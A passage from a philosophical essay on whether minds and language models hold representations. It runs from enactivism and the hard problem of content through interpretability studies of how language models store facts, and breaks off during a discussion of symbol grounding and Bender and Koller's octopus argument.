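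Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, presents Herbert and a later factory robot, Baxter, as proof that complex behaviour needs no inner representation of the world. This is plausible for Herbert, but Baxter is a worse example because workers taught it a task by moving its arms, and it had to store something about what they had shown it.

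People sometimes manage without a model too. A fielder who wants to catch a high ball could estimate its speed and angle and calculate where it will land. The psychologist J. J. Gibson held that people and animals seldom need such calculations, because their own movements reveal what they need to know. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how this could apply to catching. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball stays up for T seconds and moves horizontally at speed u. For a fielder who is standing where it will land, the ball after t seconds is at

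- horizontal distance u(T − t), and
- height ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The height divided by the distance is the tangent of the angle at which she looks up. It equals gt/2u, which grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind her, and if its growth slows, the ball will land in front. If she runs so that the growth stays steady, she will get to where the ball will land without having predicted the location.

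In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out that such examples come from tasks in which what matters is present and easy to detect. They described two kinds of "representation-hungry" task, neither of which Herbert could do. In one, a person has to deal with something absent or imaginary, as when she plans a holiday or wonders what would have happened if she had taken another job. In the other, she has to pick out things that share no simple physical feature, as when she sorts valuable objects from worthless ones.

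Brooks's own laboratory produced some evidence for their view. One of his students, Maja Matarić, built a robot named Toto that could return to places it had visited. Toto stored a network of landmarks, such as walls and corridors, linked in the order it had encountered them. The network consisted of the same sort of simple behaviours as Brooks's other robots, but its links corresponded to routes, and Toto used them to find its way. This is close to what Ramsey requires of a representation.

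Enactivists usually reply that people deal with absent things by re-enacting what it is like to perceive them, or by using public aids such as words and diaries. That may be how a person plans a holiday, but it doesn't explain why a driver who heard last night that the bridge had closed turns off early this morning with no sign to prompt her. Something in her must have changed last night and lasted until morning. Enactivists can deny that this change represents the bridge, but they then have to explain in some other way why she turns off at that junction.

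### What sugar is to a bacterium

Herbert had nothing at stake in staying on, since it could be recharged a month after its batteries ran out. For many enactivists this matters more than whether it had a map. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive account in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that living beings bring forth a meaningful world through what they do, and denied that knowing consists in forming an inner picture of a world that is already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three later strands. Autopoietic enactivists derive the mind from the organisation of living things. Sensorimotor enactivists concentrate on perception, which they explain as skilled exploration. Radical enactivists want to explain all but the most sophisticated thinking without mental content.

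The autopoietic strand takes its name from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that Varela and Humberto Maturana had introduced in the 1970s. Its usual example is a bacterium. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It finds sugar as follows:

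1. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules.
2. Enzymes slowly adjust the receptors to the recent level of sugar, so that the receptors respond to a change over the last few seconds and not to the level itself.
3. When the level is rising, the cell tumbles less often.
4. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source.

The sugar gives the cell energy and material to make its membrane, its enzymes and the filaments it swims with, and these allow it to take in more sugar. Enactivists call this circular process self-production. It is precarious because a bacterium, unlike a stone, falls apart if it stops working, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it. Sugar is food only for an organism with a suitable metabolism. Enactivists call the bacterium's treatment of things as good or bad for its own continued existence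 sense-making, and they regard this as the simplest form of knowing. On their account, a program that does not have to keep itself going does not engage in sense-making.

Ezequiel Di Paolo found that the original version, which relied on self-production alone, could not explain how things could be going better or worse for a cell that is still alive, because a cell either produces itself or it doesn't. In 2005 he added that the organism must also regulate itself, changing what it does as it approaches the limits of what it can survive. This requirement also helps with the obvious counterexample of a candle flame. The flame draws in the air and melts the wax that keep it burning, and it goes out if it stops doing so, but it does nothing to avoid going out.

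The bacterium example also gives representationalists some support. The adjusted receptors are a physical record of how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, and the cell finds food by comparing that record with the present level. This might satisfy Shea's standard for a representation, though Ramsey would probably call the receptors relays. The bacterium also does something much like making a mistake. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards a form of the sugar fucose that it cannot use, because its receptor for galactose, a sugar it can use, also responds to that form of fucose. A representationalist may say that the cell misrepresents the fucose as food, while an enactivist will say only that swimming towards it does not benefit the cell.

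Enactive accounts are also difficult to extend from bacteria to chemists. Dove reports a complaint that embodied cognition works with a depleted conception of thinking, which has some force here. A chemist knows that a molecule of sucrose contains twelve carbon atoms, but this knowledge doesn't obviously help keep her alive. Enactivists answer that language and shared practices add further standards, such as getting the formula right, to the biological ones. This is plausible, but they have worked it out in much less detail than the case of the bacterium. It also leaves room for a compromise in which only living things know anything, but the more complicated ones do so with representations.

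### The hard problem of content

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin, who belong to the radical strand, tried to rule out that compromise for simple minds. Ramsey had asked what makes an inner state's content matter to what the state does. They asked how such a state could have any content in the first place, and called this the hard problem of content. One review of their 2012 book, *Radicalizing Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains that the difficulty is to account for truth, reference and accuracy in terms that a natural scientist could accept. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

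1. A state has content only if it has correctness conditions, which means that it presents things as being a certain way and is wrong if they are not that way.
2. A scientific account of simple minds can use only relations that exist in nature independently of anyone's interpretation.
3. The relation that scientists actually find between inner states and the world is covariance, in which one thing reliably varies with another.
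4. Covariance supplies no correctness conditions.
5. Therefore nothing in a scientific account gives the states of simple minds any content.

Tree rings illustrate the fourth premise. The number of rings varies with a tree's age. In a year of strange weather a tree may grow two rings, and a forester who counts them will get its age wrong. Only the forester has made an error. Another review, *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2016) in *Philosophy in Review*, quotes Hutto and Myin's conclusion that "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism". They make an exception for creatures that have learned a public language, whose shared practices set standards of truth.

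Most replies accept the fourth premise and dispute the third. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails to do so, because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Similarly, the bacterium's receptors have the function of steering it towards sugar it can use, because that is how they helped its ancestors. When fucose triggers them, they are not doing what natural selection preserved them for. Function therefore distinguishes correct from incorrect responses, which covariance cannot do because the receptors also covary with fucose.

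Hutto and Myin reply that having a function is not enough for having content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain identify two demands behind this reply. First, content must be capable of being true or false, whereas a heart that stops has failed at its function without being false. Second, content must be as fine-grained as thought. Someone can believe that there is galactose in a dish without believing that there is food in it. But what benefited the bacterium's ancestors was both galactose and food, so natural selection did not settle which of the two its receptors represent. Mann and Pain point out that the objection succeeds only if teleosemantics must meet both demands and cannot.

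Teleosemantics can probably meet the first demand in a modest form. The heart's function concerns only what the heart does, whereas the receptors work as they should only if usable sugar lies in a certain direction. This condition is outside the cell and can fail to hold. The second demand seems too strong for a bacterium. A road sign showing a leaping deer can be wrong about whether deer cross there, even if nobody has decided whether it stands for deer or for large animals.

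Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard because they accept that public language has content but deny that simple minds do. If they applied the same test to both, he argues, they would have to accept mental representations or deny that sentences have meaning. Hutto and Myin could reply that people correct each other's sentences, while a simple organism such as a bacterium has no one to correct it. But this reply appeals to how people use sentences, and a defender of representations can likewise appeal to how an organism uses its inner states.

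Even if Hutto and Myin are entirely right, much of the representationalist theory could still be true. They allow that people who have a language can have thoughts with content, which is compatible with the view that someone who knows that whales are mammals has a representation of that fact. Their argument challenges extending the theory to bacteria, frogs and unreflective human skill.

### Experiments on people

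Psychologists have mostly tested a version of conceptualization on which people understand words about actions partly by simulating those actions in the motor system, the parts of the brain that control movement. The best-known evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the action in the sentence, such as a movement towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds.

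In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. They published their predictions and methods of analysis in advance, including a rule to treat an effect below about 50 milliseconds as negligible. They recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278. Each participant held down a key while listening to a sentence and, if it made sense, released the key to press another one nearer to the body or further away. The main measure was the time from the start of the sentence to the release.

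No laboratory found a statistically significant effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Among native English speakers, the average times were 1,928 and 1,942 milliseconds when the movement matched the sentence, and 1,929 and 1,941 when it didn't, so both pairs average 1,935.

Morey and colleagues nevertheless deny that their result is a critical blow to embodied accounts of language. They tested one version of one experiment, and other researchers have found effects with different hand movements and have recorded motor system activity while people listen to or read words about actions. This caution is reasonable, but the recordings are limited as evidence because the motor activity could be part of understanding a word such as "shovel" or could follow it.

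Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza have tried to separate these possibilities by studying people born without fully developed arms, whose brains cannot simulate arm movements they have never made. In their 2019 paper, *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, two such people and 20 others judged as quickly as possible whether French verbs named concrete or abstract actions. One of the two, a man, wrote with his feet but had never used a saw. If motor simulation helped people to understand verbs, he should have been especially quick and accurate with verbs for actions he had performed. The researchers compared his performance on 116 such verbs with his performance on 40 verbs for actions he had never performed, then compared the difference with that of people who had performed all the actions.

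He had a smaller advantage than five of his nine matched controls, and the other participant had a smaller one than five of her eleven. These samples are too small to rule out a modest contribution from the motor system. The researchers estimated that 64% of people would show a larger advantage than the man, with an uncertainty range of 27% to 92%. The task also required very little knowledge of the actions, since someone can tell that sawing is a concrete action without knowing much about how to saw.

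A related experiment undermines an older argument for simulation. People take longer to judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that researchers took this delay as evidence that people solve the task by imagining the movement. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who was as fast and accurate as other people and was also slower with the awkward positions. He had never moved a hand, so the delay does not have to come from simulating the movement.

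Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, reported on five people born without typical arms and concluded that vision alone could be enough to recognise actions, even when the display was very poor. After testing three more people, they revised that conclusion in Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. The eight participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing a guitar, in clips that lengthened step by step. They needed a median of 4.3 steps to recognise an action, compared with 4.7 for 27 controls.

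The participants then saw actors shown only as 12 moving dots. The seven with legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 for the controls. The eighth participant, who had been born without legs as well, did worse than the controls on both. When the researchers showed the same arm actions as ordinary mimes, the participants recognised nearly all of them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight and that simulation helps when the view is poor.

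Defenders of simulation can reply that people born without arms may compensate with unusually good vision, while other people still rely on simulation. The researchers accept this possibility but note that some patients who lose control of their movements as adults still recognise actions normally.

Together, the experiments count against the idea that motor simulation is necessary for understanding words about actions or for recognising familiar actions. They do little to settle the dispute over representation, because on most accounts a motor simulation is itself an inner representation, and so is the visual knowledge that Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose instead. They also do not test the enactive account. The man who had never used a saw had looked after himself with his feet for 53 years, so he had long experience of acting in the world. All human participants are also alive, so experiments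 on people cannot show whether knowing requires life. The enactive claim that only a living being can know anything therefore has to rest on philosophical argument or on what people discover about machines.

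## What a language model stores

Premise U2 of the understanding argument is that language models hold and use accurate representations of many subjects. Researchers can test this more directly than any comparable claim about brains, because they can read every number in a network, alter any of them and run the network again. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent, because they are not labelled.

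### A network that learned two family trees

The oldest evidence comes from a network that Hinton built in the mid-1980s. He drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contained 104 facts of the form "Colin's father is James", using twelve relations such as father, wife and niece. The network received a person and a relation and had to name the person who completed the fact. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or in the youngest generation.

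Hinton connected every person's input unit to the same six units, which were too few for each person to have one. He trained the network twice on 100 of the facts, starting from different random weights each time, and held back the other four. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

The network managed this by encoding features in its six units that Hinton had not supplied. One unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. These features are useful because they depend on family relations in regular ways. A father, for example, is one generation above his child and has the same nationality. Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network treated an English person much like the Italian in the same position, and what it learned about one family helped it with the other.

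According to the abstract of Hinton's 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, the network stored no sentences but could complete sentences it had never seen. The test was very small, with only four facts, and the network covered only 24 people. But the six units were the only route from a person's name to the answer, so the network must have used them. Ramsey thought most connectionist models contain only relays. The generation unit looks more like part of a map, because its values matched the order of the generations and the network relied on that match.

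Hinton regards today's language models as descendants of this network. Only experiments on them can show whether they hold knowledge in the same way.

### How weights hold a fact

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

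In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory with keys and values. In a simple version, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one position. Each key k and each value v is a list of weights. The product x·k is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it measures how well the input fits the key. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. The layer therefore adds up its values, each in proportion to how well its key fits.

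Suppose x = (2, 0, 1) at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in", and that the layer has three keys. To keep the example short, each value has only two numbers, one favouring "Paris" and one favouring "Rome".

| Key | x·k | f(x·k) | Value (Paris, Rome) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

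The contributions add up to (6, 1). If nothing else affected the choice, the model would give "Paris" a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or about 99.3%. A real layer has thousands of keys, many of which respond to any given input, and later layers change the result.

Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in 2022. Their method had three steps:

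1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle".
3. They put the recorded activations back a few at a time and checked when "Seattle" returned.

Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name was especially effective, and much of the effect came from the feed-forward layers there. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of a single layer so that the key for a subject retrieved a different value. In the example above, replacing the first value, (2, 0), with (0, 2) changes the total to (0, 7), and the model outputs "Rome". Real edits of this kind also changed the model's answers to reworded prompts but left most unrelated facts unchanged.

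In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether each fact is stored in one place, and found that the layer where tracing located a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that a small change in the weights can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored only where the change was made. In the same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits often failed to carry over to other facts that follow from the new one. After an edit that changes a footballer's club, for instance, the model might still name his old league. If the model had a mental sentence of Fodor's kind in its belief box, it could infer the new league from the new club.

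Lukas Berglund and colleagues described another limit in 2023, which they called the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it was right 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They also trained models on invented facts stated in one direction. When asked for these facts in reverse, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

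The key-value picture suggests why. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" builds a key that fits Cruise and a value that favours Pfeiffer, but it doesn't build a key that fits Pfeiffer. The difficulty disappears when the statement is in the prompt, because the model can then read it in either direction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers can reduce the problem by training on text that states a fact in both directions. Even so, the result shows that training can put less into the weights than a fact as people normally understand one, since someone who knows that a is b's mother normally also knows that b is a's child.

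### How much the weights can hold

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where a product built on a language model can keep information: the weights, the context (the text the model is currently processing), and external stores, such as a database that the product searches. If a chatbot remembers a user's birthday from last week, the product has saved the birthday in an external store and copied it into the context. Only the weights hold what the model learned in training.

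John Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity of the weights in 2025. They trained models on random strings of bits. A random string has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it, and any improvement in prediction measures how many bits the model has stored. As the researchers supplied more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest model in their study had about 1.5 billion weights. If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion, its capacity is

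8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had used models trained on invented biographies to estimate a capacity of about 2 bits per weight, which would give 2 gigabytes. Either amount would fit on a memory stick.

Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the higher estimate, this model can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Even well-compressed English needs a few bits per token, so the weights could hold less than a thousandth of the training text. As Lin notes, models do reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the training text. But no model could answer most questions by looking up a stored passage, and Lin rightly denies that a model is a table of ready-made completions. A model has to rely mostly on regularities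 that many texts share, as Hinton's network relied on generations.

The estimates limit how much arbitrary detail, such as telephone numbers, a model can hold, but not how many truths it can produce. The rule for adding two numbers, for example, takes few bits to store and yields endlessly many sums.

### Reading a property from activations

To find out whether a model represents something in particular, researchers often train a probe, a small program that tries to read a property from the activations. A linear probe computes

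estimate = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations and training chooses the numbers w and b. The researcher might record a model's activations for thousands of place names, fit a probe to predict their latitudes, and then test it on places left out of the fitting. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The best-known study of this kind is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Its probes read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Meta's Llama 2 models, with R² values of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Gurnee and Tegmark regarded a representation of space and time as a necessary part of a larger model of the world.

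In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026), a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, repeated the test with static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Each word's vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained probes on the averages. On Gurnee and Tegmark's list of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, these probes predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Probes trained on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights reached 0.87 and 0.78.

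Some of the gap arose because a word average does not distinguish one Springfield or Henry from another. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, the latter about as good as Llama 2's score on the same people.

Even a very rough map could produce these high scores. Guessing the average position of places in the same country would score 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's latitude estimates and the true values was only 0.35. Still, half of Llama 2's estimates were within about 760 kilometres of the right place, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. But when Barenholtz left a continent out of the fitting, every probe did worse on that continent's places than guessing the average position would have done.

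He found a similar pattern with emotions. Other researchers had asked a model to write stories in which a character feels a certain emotion, without using the word for it. Using averaged word vectors, he identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of the stories, while guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Stories about grief share words even when none of them contains the word "grief".

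*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically where such structure comes from. How often two place names occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates. The paper proves that simple word-vector models trained on such text arrange places on a curved sheet, historical dates along a curve, and months in a circle. It finds the same shapes in larger models.

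The sheet may still be a map. A surveyor's map also comes from a long list of measurements, and a rat presumably builds its cognitive map from sights and smells that occur together. That depends on whether the model uses the sheet to work something out. A probe cannot settle this, because the researcher, not the model, chooses w and b. A forester can count a tree's rings even though the tree makes no use of them. Barenholtz accepts that his comparison leaves the question open, and claims only that successful decoding doesn't show that language models have models of the world. The largest model he tested dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so bigger ones may contain better maps.

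### Changing activations

To test whether a model uses a state, researchers change the activations in the middle of a run. They then check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect if the state represented what they think it does.

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in 2022 on a small transformer known as Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. The researchers generated about 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

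Their probes used the activations to classify each square as empty, black or white, and were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified a certain disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. If the network was using the probed state as a board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the network could not have memorised.

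Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe was enough to detect that distinction once researchers looked for it.

The Othello result meets Ramsey's standard better than any other early result. The network's internal states correspond to squares, the network uses this correspondence to pick its moves, and the states can be wrong about the board. However, unlike text about cities or diseases, the network's training data reflected little besides a complete and simple set of rules.

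### Street maps and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can perform nearly perfectly without a coherent map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route to a new destination.

The researchers then checked whether the networks kept track of position. The same continuations should be possible after any two routes to the same intersection, and at least some should differ after routes to different intersections. The networks often failed these tests. The street map reconstructed from their directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Forcing a detour on about 1% of turns cut one network's success from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wanderings, which cover more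 of the city, performed much better with detours.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues turned to physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in about 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions with great accuracy. Newton explained such orbits by a force that grows with the masses of two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

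F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict this force and searched for a simple formula that fitted its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned separate shortcuts for different cases.

This result is good evidence against inferring a general law from accurate predictions, but weaker evidence against representation as such. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a network that only has to extend an orbit needs to represent the orbit, not the force. Similarly, in the same study, an Othello network trained further to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places, but its mistaken board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network may therefore represent the board only as precisely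 as its task requires. As the detours show, a representation accurate enough for ordinary routes may be useless after a wrong turn.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The networks in the Othello, street and orbit studies were small and specialised. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models, which people use for everyday work. The researchers looked for activation patterns that make a model likely to produce a certain word, either immediately or later. They did this in three steps:

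1. At a given layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations h would change the activations at the final layer. They averaged the answer over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J.
2. For any new h, multiplying by J predicts the typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output step then turns this prediction into a score for each token.
3. The highest-scoring tokens give a list of words that the model is, in a sense, ready to use. Each token has its own pattern, and the researchers call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

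One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was high on the list in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in h. If h contained five units of "spider" and one of "ant", for example, the swap would leave one of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

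Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "ant" pattern simply contains some "6" by also swapping the patterns that represent the answers. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. On 50 prompts that required such an intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

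They also tested whether different processes read the same pattern. After they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. We would expect this of a reusable representation. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), points out that separate copies of the country for each question would not all have changed together. The result was much less reliable across a wider range of subjects. Swaps of countries, months, animals and number words worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps of countries worked most often and swaps of number words least often.

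Another experiment shows that probes can be misleading, because most of what they detected had little effect of its own on the model's reasoning. The researchers built probes for the unspoken step in 90 prompts and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped that part from affecting the J-space.

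Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how has a rough parallel in these models. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, a swap could make the model misreport how many characters a line contained without changing where it broke the next one. The model's ability to write Spanish evidently doesn't depend on the state it uses to say that the text is Spanish. That ability must still depend on something in the activations and weights, which could be another representation or only relays.

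The effect on remembered facts is less clear. Anthropic says that recalling simple facts does not need the J-space, and multiple-choice scores barely changed when the researchers suppressed its most active patterns. But scores on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions that the model must answer in its own words, fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Recognising a fact among several options may depend less on the J-space than producing it does.

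Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments because Anthropic studied its own models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic did release the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. The method can also find only patterns that correspond to single tokens, although many concepts need several. Still, the spider experiment supports U2 much better than any probe does, because the model itself forms an inner state, uses it to reach an answer, and answers wrongly when someone replaces that state.

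### Does a language model store facts?

In December 2026, Barenholtz's *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* used language models to argue that the brain, like them, has no inner model of the world. The essay's introduction says that a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world" and writes one word at a time, feeding each word back in to produce the next.

The first claim is mostly right if storing a fact means keeping a sentence that states it. Hinton's network kept no sentences, and according to the capacity estimates, a language model can keep only a small fraction of its training text. The reversal curse and the failed inferences after editing also suggest that a model's weights hold something less flexible than a list of statements.

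But a fact can be stored in other ways. Suppose someone asks two copies of a model, neither with internet access, which city the Eiffel Tower is in. One answers "Paris", and the other, after an edit to a single layer, answers "Rome". The copies differ only in their weights, and the difference lasts until somebody changes the weights again. This seems to count as storage, unless only sentences can be stored. Barenholtz could reply that the weights contain a disposition to say "Paris" rather than the fact that the tower is there. That reply is somewhat plausible for GPT-2 XL, whose edited facts often didn't change its answers to related questions, but less so for Claude, which used the same internal state for France to find its capital, language and continent.

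The claim that there is no model of the world is also too sweeping. Othello-GPT had a working model of its small world. The street and orbit networks had poor ones, and Barenholtz's own evidence shows that Llama 2's geography was good for countries but bad for towns. His research paper is more careful on this point than the essay's introduction. It leaves interventions, including those on Othello-GPT, outside the scope of its argument, and anyone who denies that there is a world model would have to explain those experiments.

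A language model produces one word at a time, but it can have states about words further ahead. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night" and asked it to complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, "fight" was already active in the J-space, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, the model ended the line with "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

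Barenholtz gives a further reason for his view in an earlier essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, where he argues that words get their meaning from one another and that a model can continue a text coherently without any connection to the world. The swaps show that Claude uses a state to get from "the animal that spins webs" to the number eight, but that state could stand for spiders or only for the role of the word "spider" in English, so the swaps do not refute his argument.

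## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

The argument about understanding works only if Claude's "spider" state stands for spiders, because a record of how people use a word is not yet a representation of the thing. Researchers use the term "grounding" for whatever connects a word or inner state to the thing it is about.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her to more characters, and she never gets from the characters to anything they name. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. He used it to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who read them.

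Definitions become useful once a few words already have meaning. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats a dictionary as a network and asks how small a vocabulary a learner must bring to it. Take four entries:

- horse: an animal that a rider sits on
- rider: a person who sits on a horse
- foal: a young horse
- stable: a building for horses

Suppose the learner knows every word here except the four defined ones. She still can't work out "horse" or "rider", because she needs each to understand the other. If somebody shows her a horse, she can work out the other three words. Harnad thought that people ground their first words this way, by learning to pick things out with their senses.

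He had symbolic AI programs in mind, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection by learning to sort sensory input. But a network trained only on text gets no sensory input. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that such a network faces the same difficulty, with lists of numbers in place of symbols. They note that researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, such as the link between a word and a sensory image. That link only joins one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image comes to be about a horse. They therefore take the problem to be one of reference, the relation between a representation and what it represents.

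### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The argument runs as follows:

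1. The octopus receives only signals. It has never come across a coconut or anything else that the castaways mention on land.
2. The meaning of a message is a relation between its words and what the sender intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
3. Nobody can work out that relation from the words alone.
4. Therefore the octopus does not learn what the messages mean, however well it predicts them.
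5. A language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.
6. Therefore such a model does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it would have no sensible answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this prediction from their version of the story because language models often answer such questions plausibly. But if the octopus never fails, no test of its replies can support the argument, and premise 3 has to rest on intuition.

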